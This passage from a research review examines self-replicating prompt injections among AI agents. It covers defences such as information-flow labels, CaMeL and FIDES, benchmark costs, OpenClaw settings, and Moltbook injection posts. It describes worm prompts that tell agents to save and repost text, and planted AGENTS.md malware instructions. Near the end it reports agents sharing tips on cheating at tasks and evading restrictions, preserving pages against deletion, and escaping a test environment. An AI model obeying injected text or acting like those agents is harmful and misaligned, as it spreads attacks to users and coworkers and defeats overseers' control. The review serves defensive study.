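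Tracking the source of each value in an action, instead of tainting everything, restored the legitimate action in 9 of the 13 cases and blocked the attacker's values in all 13. For example, the software could pay a trusted bill even with an untrusted note beside it, as long as the recipient and amount came from the bill. But finer tracking needs accurate records. When a memory's record left out its untrusted source, MemLineage's default settings let the attack through. RTW-A's blunter rule avoids that particular mistake by tainting everything the model writes after the read.

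### Who clears the label

RTW-A never lets a model approve its own output. Wiping the model's context restores its powers but also erases Ben's request. The remaining options are automatic checks and human approval.

People are not very good at spotting dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making that check the default. Infected emails may be easier or harder to spot than dangerous commands, but if the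 same rates applied, human approval would lower a reproduction number of 3.8 only to about 3.3, while the automatic check would lower it to about 0.4.

Human review worked better in a simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026). Asking a reviewer about permitted actions that involved tainted data cut attack success from 23.1% to 8.7%. This required 0.57 reviews per ordinary task and lowered task completion by 0.8%. However, the reviewer's reliability was an assumption, and the remaining risk grew when the simulated reviewer became tired.

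Asking people fewer questions tires them less. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains ten tasks for an agent, and the user could approve each action or approve the email once. Their agent tracks which data is untrusted and plans around it, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than an earlier system. The drawback is that approving a whole email also approves any line the user overlooked, so one careless click by Ana could clear both Ben's ten requests and a note at the bottom.

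In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make each approval much narrower. The main model sees a reference to an untrusted memory instead of its text, and a person or a checking model must confirm the exact value before a sensitive tool can use it. They proved that stored outside text can reach a sensitive action only through such a confirmation, and they checked the core of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. They chose this design because blocking all influence from untrusted memory would also block legitimate tasks that depend on it.

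RTW-A's theorem doesn't guarantee that approvals are correct, so wherever the software asks for approval instead of refusing, its protection depends on how often those approvals are wrong. *EVOMAL* (2026) makes the same point about a quarantine for skills that coding agents write for themselves. Once a reviewer can release skills, the quarantine's protection depends on the reviewer's error rate.

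### If nobody clears it

Without a way to clear labels, a team of agents running RTW-A could stall almost immediately. If a coding agent reads a planning agent's request and the software treats that message as untrusted, the coding agent can no longer run its code or report back. The same restrictions that stop prompts from spreading would also keep the team from finishing the job.

A milder policy might let agents with tainted data keep working and block only some of their actions. Labels would then build up, a problem known as label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of 5 to 20 agents, without running any language models. Some tool calls introduced a label for sensitive data, and every agent that received labelled data kept the label permanently. Labels for untrusted data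 would spread by the same rule. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

How much usefulness the team lost depended on its layout, but even the best possible layout lost some. With five working agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, passing everything through a central agent raised the loss by about 5 percentage points over the best layout, and a ring raised it by about 3. Spreading the work over more agents helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them.

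Densely connected teams lost the least, because data could go straight to the agent that needed it without leaving its label on other agents. But dense connections also make a self-replicating prompt harder to contain. A fully connected team of 5 agents has 10 links, and a team of 20 has 190, all of which the software has to monitor. If it misses a message, the prompt can also reach more agents.

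## Single-agent benchmarks: what separating data from control costs

RTW-A takes powers away from a model after it has read outside text. In a stricter form of capability separation, the model that chooses actions never reads that text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind. Other researchers have since measured how much CaMeL reduces task completion and increases time and computing, but only on single agents and with prompts that didn't copy themselves.

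### One request, two models

CaMeL splits an agent's work between two models, which can be copies of the same one. As *ToolFence* (2026) describes it, a planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a Python-like language. A restricted interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. A reading model handles outside text, but it has no tools and can only return answers.

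Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send the holiday rota to Ben, whose address is in the notes from Monday's meeting. The planning model might write:

```
notes   = read_file("Monday notes")
address = ask_reader("What is Ben's email address?", notes)
rota    = read_file("Holiday rota")
send_email(to=address, attachment=rota)
```

The interpreter runs these lines in order. It marks the notes as untrusted because other people can edit them, and it also marks the address as untrusted because it came from the notes. The planning model works only with the names "notes" and "address" and never receives the contents.

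Before the interpreter sends the email, it checks the source of each value against a policy. A strict policy might require the recipient's address to come from Ana herself, so the interpreter would either refuse to send the rota or ask her first. A looser policy might only require that the recipient already has permission to read the rota, which would let the interpreter send it to Ben but not to a stranger.

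Suppose someone has added a line to the notes telling assistants to email the whole company. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this line also chooses the next action, whereas CaMeL's program is already written by then and contains one email to one address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of such designs, concludes that an injection can't add an action and can only make an answer wrong. The model that reads the notes might still return the attacker's address instead of Ben's, so the interpreter has to check values as well as actions.

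Spotlighting is a weaker form of separation, because the same model still reads the outside text and chooses the actions.

### How AgentDojo keeps score

Most measurements of CaMeL use the AgentDojo benchmark. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security tests, each of which combines a task with an attack. The current version has more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The tasks are set in four simulated environments: an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel service and the workplace chat program Slack.

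AgentDojo places each injection where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent finishes, ordinary code rather than another model checks the result, for example to see whether money has moved. Researchers usually report the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it and the share of attacks that succeed.

### Separation alone and separation with checks

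In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 bank tasks with two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. They tested it with and without its policy checks. Without the checks, only the separation between planning and reading remained.

With the checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model, a drop of almost half. Separation alone stopped 617 of 622 attacks, and adding the checks stopped every attack in the runs that finished.

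This result probably understates the value of the checks, because AgentDojo's attacks were fixed. About two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack needed an action that a sensible plan for the task would never include, so separation alone defeated them. The checks matter for the remaining third, such as an attack that changes the recipient of a payment the user requested. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on attacks of that kind.

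Garby and colleagues also found places where CaMeL's interpreter fails to track a label, and they built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs. Randori's planning model can approve the use of a particular untrusted value before any outside text arrives. For example, based on Ana's request, it might allow the amount on a bill to go into a payment.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built by Microsoft researchers. Its planning model chooses one action at a time instead of writing a whole program. The software replaces untrusted results with variable names, and the planner can query a separate model about their contents. If the planner reads a variable's contents itself, the software restricts its later actions, much as RTW-A does.

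The table compares the three systems on the bank tasks. Costa and colleagues measured the results for GPT-4o, and Garby and colleagues measured those for GPT-5.2.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 33% |
| FIDES, checks off | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 5% |
| FIDES, checks on | GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 0.4% |
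| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0% |
| Randori, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 0.5% |

FIDES and CaMeL were tested with different models, so the table can't be used to rank them. Garby and colleagues didn't run an undefended agent, and because they used only 16 tasks, their completion rates have margins of error of around 20 percentage points or more.

The table shows that separating data from control and enforcing the policy checks each reduce the number of tasks completed. Most of the loss with FIDES came from the separation, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A stronger model, o1, handled the variables much better. With the checks off, it completed only 6.3% fewer tasks across all four settings than an ordinary agent did. The loss from separation should keep shrinking as models improve, but the loss from the checks is harder to reduce because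 no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

Randori avoided most of that second drawback by leaving a specific risk open. Both successful attacks on it involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule based on where data comes from can't distinguish a real bill from a false one when both would come from the same untrusted file.

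CaMeL has also resisted attacks that are revised after they fail. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised each injection over six rounds, using only the number of successes as feedback. These revisions raised the attack success rate against one purpose-built classifier from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o mini. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defenses overall, but it also reduced normal task completion the most on four of the five models. The search was short and the attacking model was not told which defense it faced, so this was a milder test than a fully adapted attack.

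### Tasks that depend on what the text says

A planner can't write a program for instructions it hasn't read. *AutoDojo* sorts tasks by how much the user leaves for outside text to specify. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" includes everything the agent needs. For "Pay the bill in this file", the agent has to get the amount and the recipient from the file. For "Do everything on my to-do list", it also has to get the actions from the list.

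CaMeL can plan the second kind of task, but its checks may refuse the payment because the recipient came from an untrusted file. The third kind doesn't fit the design. In one of Garby and colleagues' runs with the checks off, the planning model got around this by writing a program that chose its tools based on a file's contents. The program completed the task as requested, but an attack also succeeded because outside text could again determine which tools were used.

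Costa and colleagues classified about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as ones in which the right sequence of actions depends on the data. These made up 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks. Separating data from control would therefore disrupt some jobs much more than others. An assistant that summarizes email and books rooms on request would lose little, but one that works through a queue of requests from colleagues could lose most of its usefulness.

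Separation works worst on tasks where the user leaves the choice of action to outside text, and these tasks are also the most vulnerable without it. On undefended GPT-4o mini agents, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on these tasks, compared with 43% to 64% on other kinds. Two other systems that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and DRIFT, resisted attacks well on these tasks, but they often permitted only tools that read information. That restriction blocks the attack but also prevents the agent from completing a to-do list.

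FIDES partly solves this by limiting the reading model to yes-or-no answers or choices from a short list. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to check her email for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The planner learns only whether there is a request, and if there is, it has the reading model extract the date and names into fixed fields. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so choosing one of eight tasks carries at most 3 bits, while a 30-word note in ordinary text takes more than 1,000. An attacker could still cause the wrong choice but couldn't get the note itself through to the planner. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo runs, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

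### Added time and computing

CaMeL is slow because the planning model has to write a program, rewrite it after errors and wait for the reading model. *AttriGuard* measured the average cost of an AgentDojo task under attack.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defense | Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 11.5 | 165.5 | 14.2 | 105.4 |
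| Input tokens | 11,924 | 126,572 | 22,770 | 89,720 |
| Output tokens | 811 | 22,727 | 467 | 3,242 |

A wait of nearly three minutes might be acceptable for paying a bill overnight, but not for a quick reply to Ben. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a much smaller increase with GPT-4o: the median task took 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The models differ, and a median doesn't reflect the effect of a few tasks that use far more tokens, such as those in which the program fails repeatedly. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo, more than twice as many as Progent or DRIFT.

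Later designs suggest that much of this loss comes from CaMeL's particular method. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call just before it runs, comparing its effects with what the user authorized. It reduced normal task completion by at most three percentage points on any of eight benchmarks, and had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons. But it didn't stop every attack, and the agent may already have read the malicious text by the time *PACE* checks its actions.

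### Carrying the label to the next agent

A label that disappears when one agent writes to another would be little use against a self-replicating prompt. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested labels that follow a task through a team of agents. The software labels risks such as access to passwords, copies the labels onto every later message, and holds irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path.

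Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. When Dai and colleagues adapted the attacks to SafeFlow, 22.7% succeeded, versus 85.9% against undefended teams. Teams with SafeFlow completed 89% to 92% of harmless tasks, compared with 94% to 97% for undefended teams. On harmful tasks, SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds.

When only three of SafeFlow's seven kinds of label could pass between agents, attack success rose from 12.7% to 22.8%, even though each agent's own checks were unchanged. This result is the most relevant to contagion. However, SafeFlow is less strict than CaMeL because a language model assigns some of the labels and can miss a risk. Also, many of the attacks were harmful requests from the user rather than text planted in a document.

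*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) limits what agents can delegate. Each agent gets only the permissions that both its own role and the previous agent allow. If a planning agent may read files and send email, and a coding agent's role covers reading files and running code, the coding agent may only read files when it works for the planner. Muruaga tested the limits by inserting the malicious action directly, as if the model had already obeyed the attacker. The rate of data theft in AgentDojo fell to zero, from 75% to 100% depending on the setting. Task completion was 8.6 points lower in one configuration and 13.9 points lower in another.

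These limits would restrict what an infected agent could do, but they don't check the wording of permitted messages. Muruaga also assumes that the attacker can't act across sessions, but a prompt in a persistent file can.

An infected agent might also try to remove a label before passing a message on. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, prevent this by having the software sign the "untrusted" label with a key that no agent holds. Unsigned labels worked within one trusted system but failed once a message had passed through a compromised agent, while signed labels still blocked dangerous actions. The protection covers only messages that go through the software, so it would end when Ana's assistant emailed someone at another company.

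Memory remains a weak point for this kind of tracking. *AgentCap* (2026) reports no successful attacks with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, but leaves tracking through persistent memory and across sessions to future work. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) tested 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks and found that a tracker modeled on FIDES detected far fewer paths from untrusted text to an action than their own tool did. Their tool looks for rewording and for influence that persists in memory, but it can't stop a prompt from spreading because it reviews records after the fact.

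### From one agent to an outbreak

A self-replicating prompt that reaches a CaMeL-style assistant can't choose a new recipient or tool, so it can't make the assistant write to another colleague, install a skill package or edit a startup file unless the user's request already called for that. The attack on OpenClaw needed to edit a startup file, so strict separation should have stopped it. Zhang and colleagues' written rule that outside text is data barely changed the attack's success rate, because it relied on the model to enforce the separation.

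Morris II would be harder to stop this way, because it could spread in replies that users were going to send anyway. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that the reading model is still open to injection, so a reply it drafts could carry further injections to the user's coworkers. If Ana asks her assistant to answer Ben's email, the reading model might write a polite answer with the self-replicating prompt at the bottom. The plan, the tool and the recipient would be what Ana intended, but the prompt could still infect an unprotected assistant at Ben's end.

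Separating data from control could even help a prompt survive being passed between agents. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to send the top three emails in a mailbox to someone on Slack. The planner passes the emails along by variable name without reading them. This satisfies their policy because outside text didn't influence the choice of action. But any prompt hidden in the emails reaches the recipient word for word, whereas ordinary agents often reword a prompt or leave it out.

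Single-agent benchmarks tend to treat this kind of copying as harmless. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that changed only the text of an answer as real successes. Garby and colleagues describe a travel test in AgentDojo that scores an attack as successful when an agent merely quotes a hotel review containing the injected text, and several systems' developers have discounted this test. Ignoring such copying is reasonable for a single agent, but in a population, quoting the text to another agent could be enough to infect it.

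As with RTW-A, the effect on an outbreak depends on how many agents have the protection. Suppose each copy of a prompt that reaches an ordinary agent leads to 3 new copies, as in the five-contact office. Suppose also that each copy that reaches a protected agent leads to 0.5 new copies, all in messages its user requested. If p is the share of protected agents and agents meet at random, the reproduction number, counted in copies, is

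3(1 − p) + 0.5p.

The average number of agents that each infected agent goes on to infect falls below one when more than 80% of agents have the protection. If protected agents passed on nothing, 67% would be enough. The average of 0.5 new infections from each infected agent with the protection is an assumption, and it would be higher in an office where people forward a lot of email.

No published experiment appears to have tested CaMeL, FIDES or a similar design against self-replicating prompts. The permissions test in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* comes closest, but it did not separate planning from reading. That separation would stop an outbreak is therefore only an inference from single-agent results. It is a strong inference for prompts that need a new recipient, a new tool or a change to a startup file to spread, but a weak one for prompts that can spread in an ordinary reply. Experimenters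 could gather part of the missing evidence with AgentDojo by adding a copying instruction to its injections and counting how many of a protected agent's outgoing messages contain it.

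## Deployed agents: which protections operators use and what has spread

The protection that worked best in the OpenClaw trials is missing from all public OpenClaw settings. On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for every publicly indexed copy of the program's main settings file. They found 104 files from 88 projects, and 82 files remained after they removed duplicates and files their software couldn't read.

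| Kind of file | Files | Command limits | Sandbox | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of users' own settings | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All readable files, including templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

All three files that limited commands were templates published for others to copy. No file turned on the sandbox, the only built-in control that stopped the prompt in those trials.

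Finding no sandbox in 36 backups is compatible with up to 9.7% of agents being sandboxed, if the backups are a random sample. Even that share would make little difference to an outbreak. If sandboxed agents passed nothing on and agents met at random, the reproduction number would fall from 3.8 in the undefended trials to about 3.4.

The files are not a random sample, though, because a company that locks down its agents has little reason to publish how it does so. The survey also covered only particular settings inside OpenClaw, so it would have missed an owner who runs the whole program in a virtual machine. A virtual machine protects the rest of the computer, but a prompt could still persist in AGENTS.md, which is inside the virtual machine with the agent.

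### Why authentication doesn't stop the prompt

Many of these users had clearly thought about security, since 29 of the 36 backups required authentication. With authentication on, OpenClaw's gateway, the program that receives requests for the agent, accepts only callers who can prove they have access. This keeps a stranger from giving Ana's assistant orders directly.

The gateway checks who is calling but not what the text contains, so a self-replicating prompt can reach the model through an authorized request. If Ana, who has access, asks her assistant to read the tea rota, the assistant reads the note containing the prompt as part of that task. A message from Ben's infected assistant can also arrive through a group chat that the assistant already follows. In both cases, the gateway has finished its check before the model reads the prompt.

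### Templates that leave the startup files open

Zhang and colleagues also downloaded 393 soul files from the two largest community collections. Their software found security rules of some kind in 177 of them (45%), typically about privacy, such as never recording access keys. Both collections contain only text files, so copying a file from them does not turn on a sandbox or a command limit.

The paper's discussion of written rules says that "fewer than 5" of the 393 templates tell an agent to protect its own configuration files, but its survey found none. The mismatch might be because the strict rule used in the OpenClaw trials came from a separately published set of files, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two counts. Either way, at most about 1% of the templates contain such a rule, and in the OpenClaw trials it slowed the prompt without stopping it.

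A count of templates also doesn't show how many agents use a given rule, because one popular template could shape thousands of assistants, and owners can add their own rules after copying it.

### What approval prompts cost their users

OpenClaw can ask its owner for approval before it runs a command. Zhang and colleagues found 14 GitHub reports of problems with this approval system, dated February to April 2026. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals, and then downgraded.

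This is one person's estimate, posted where people report problems, and someone who sees two approval prompts a day has no reason to post there. The report is good evidence that approvals can be burdensome enough to make an owner give up on them, but weak evidence of how burdensome they usually are. The approvals would also have done little to contain self-replicating prompts, since command limits barely reduced spread in the OpenClaw trials.

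Two other reports describe approvals that failed. One user chose "Always Allow" for a harmless command that displays the current user's name, and OpenClaw put the shell itself on the approved list, which bypassed the approval system entirely. Another user found that a security setting had no effect in version 2026.3.31. So even a survey that could read every private settings file might overstate how well agents are protected.

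### OpenClaw's defaults since the survey

Zhang and colleagues recommended that OpenClaw ship with the sandbox on. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article from The Register. The release also tightened authentication. Setup now blocks any network installation that would expose the agent without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026).

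The default does not seem to have changed by the autumn. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a user's test of version 2026.9.3, in which OpenClaw's security audit flagged the disabled sandbox as a critical problem and the agent could change and delete files outside its workspace. The audit helps owners who run it and act on the result, but a safer default would also protect those who don't.

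Some new features could affect how a prompt spreads. Several people can now share one agent's session, which gives the agent more sources of text, and the developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary. An incognito mode skips the automatic memory on disk, which could shorten an infection, but the agent's tools can still write files, so a prompt might reach AGENTS.md.

Stricter defaults are possible. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that a built-in profile of its coding agent, Codex, lets commands edit a project's files but keeps the agent's settings folder read-only and blocks network access. Commands then can't download the packages a project needs unless the user grants more access. The profile also leaves a gap, because commands could presumably still edit an AGENTS.md file elsewhere in the project.

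### Injected prompts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and registered more than a million agents in its first week. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, examined 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours. They found that 506 (2.6%) contained instructions meant to manipulate the agents reading them. One account, thehackerman, wrote 60 of these, nearly all duplicates of a request to upvote the post and follow an account.

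The 506 posts tried to get the agents reading them to follow instructions, but Riegler and Gautam did not measure how many obeyed. Many of the posts were probably not self-replicating, since an agent can upvote a post without copying it.

Repeated text on Moltbook is weak evidence of infection, because anyone with an OpenClaw agent can tell it to publish a text word for word. Riegler says in *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from his own institute, Simula, that the most prolific manipulators had instructions to behave that way. The Decoder's *Moltbook the thriving social network for AI agents* quotes researchers who found the site's activity fully consistent with human-controlled automation.

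*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that Moltbook introduced a test in early February, days after thehackerman's campaign, to verify that accounts belonged to agents. Such a test may keep out simple scripts, but it wouldn't keep out infected agents, because they are still real agents.

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) covered a larger set of posts over 78 days and flagged 9,247 of 2.6 million, or 0.35%. The share fell from 2.6% mostly because the number of other posts grew, and much of that growth was spam and cryptocurrency promotion. The number of flagged posts per day fell much less, from about 169 to about 119.

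Even that comparison is rough. The archive flags posts using 11 fixed text patterns, which can catch a harmless tutorial and miss a reworded attack, and the earlier count may have used different patterns. The collector also captured fewer than a tenth of the posts on the busiest day. Replies, where an agent might reveal that it had obeyed, are mostly missing. Only 24% of the posts that reported comments have even one comment in the archive.

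Blocking every post that contains instructions would be a blunt remedy, because agents on Moltbook often gave each other instructions. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found language urging some action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. Gautam and colleagues point to the same study's finding that risky posts drew significantly more norm-enforcing replies than neutral posts did. Those replies may have worked a little like the alarms that agents raised in the simulated chemistry laboratory, although nobody has measured whether the replies stopped readers from obeying the posts.

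### Tracing the copies

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for actual transmission. They started with 1.4 million Moltbook posts published up to 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign for one cryptocurrency token, which halved the number. A keyword search left about 35,000 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, from some 400 authors, as real attempts to spread something. The researchers then searched for related posts by shared links and unusual names, by identical runs of ten words, and by similar meaning. All three methods found essentially the same clusters.

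In nearly every cluster, one or a handful of accounts had written most of the posts. The clearest case was an invitation to post in a particular forum. It included instructions to save the request in memory and add the full invitation to every later post, so it had all the parts of a self-replicating prompt. Seven accounts posting in step produced most of the copies. Some other agents followed the instructions, but they stopped soon after the seven did, so the prompt had spread at most one hop.

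A mock religion called Crustafarianism was a partial exception. One agent wrote most of its posts, but others kept posting briefly after that agent slowed down. Its installation command replaced an agent's soul file, much like the hybrid attack in the simulated social network. But other agents passed on the command in fewer than ten posts, and some of the interest may have come from human owners who had read about the religion. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread.

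In the laboratory, by contrast, prompts spread readily between undefended OpenClaw agents. Dilution is a likely reason for the difference, since an infected agent in the trials could keep trying to persuade a clean one, while a post on Moltbook competes with thousands of others. The simulated network supports this explanation, because posts there lost their effect once agents had mixed them with other material.

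Attackers may also have had little reason to try harder. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that any post on such a site can reach any agent, so flooding it with automated posts may be easier than writing a prompt that copies itself. A self-replicating prompt would be more useful inside a company, where outsiders can reach only a few of the agents.

Deliberate protection seems the least likely explanation, because few of the published settings include any. But nobody knows what settings the agents that read these posts had, or how many ran on models that would have refused anyway. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need records of which agents loaded a post, what they saved and what they wrote afterwards, on Moltbook and elsewhere. The public posts show only what agents wrote on Moltbook, so an agent that saved the invitation and then forwarded it by email would look the same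 as one that ignored it.

### Incidents outside Moltbook

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have confirmed an outbreak of a self-replicating prompt among deployed agents. OpenAI's self-replicating injections stayed in simulation, and Cross reports that the company plans to train future models against self-reproduction. The Anthropic report in CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* concerns a different danger, in which models copy themselves from device to device rather than agents passing on text.

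The closest thing to a working example in a commercial product is a demonstration in Microsoft Copilot for Word. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, describes how Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document. When a user asked Copilot to draw on that document, it copied the instructions into the new file, which could then infect the next one. Microsoft confirmed the behavior, but two attempts to fix it failed, and Måløy published after 144 days with no fix in place. The worm should spread more slowly because a person has to reuse an infected file at each step, but people often reuse reports and templates.

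Attackers have also used parts of the cycle against real targets. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file in a customer's downloads folder with instructions for agents to install malware and steal access tokens. The company stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The article doesn't mention any instruction to copy the file to other agents.

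In another case, an agent tried to recruit other systems without a self-replicating message. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec used a decoy AI system to catch a malicious agent that was looking for exposed systems to take over. Symantec did not say how many such agents it had caught. Authentication is a sensible defense against this kind of search, but only 2 of the 14 active OpenClaw deployments required it.

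The largest known case of deployed agents passing text to one another took place on a small German wiki for programmers. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents, which used the site to share advice on cheating at tasks and getting around restrictions. The article describes no prompt that told its readers to copy it, so this was not a worm. The pages were still hard to remove, because when the administrators began deleting them in alphabetical order in June, agents made backup copies, and one left directions to a page whose name began with ZZZ.

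The activity began in May, but its scale became known only in late August, when two outside researchers searched the internet for traces of unauthorized agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites another incident in 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and operated inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for days before anyone detected them. The wiki was public, but a prompt moving through private mailboxes and shared folders would leave outsiders much less to find.
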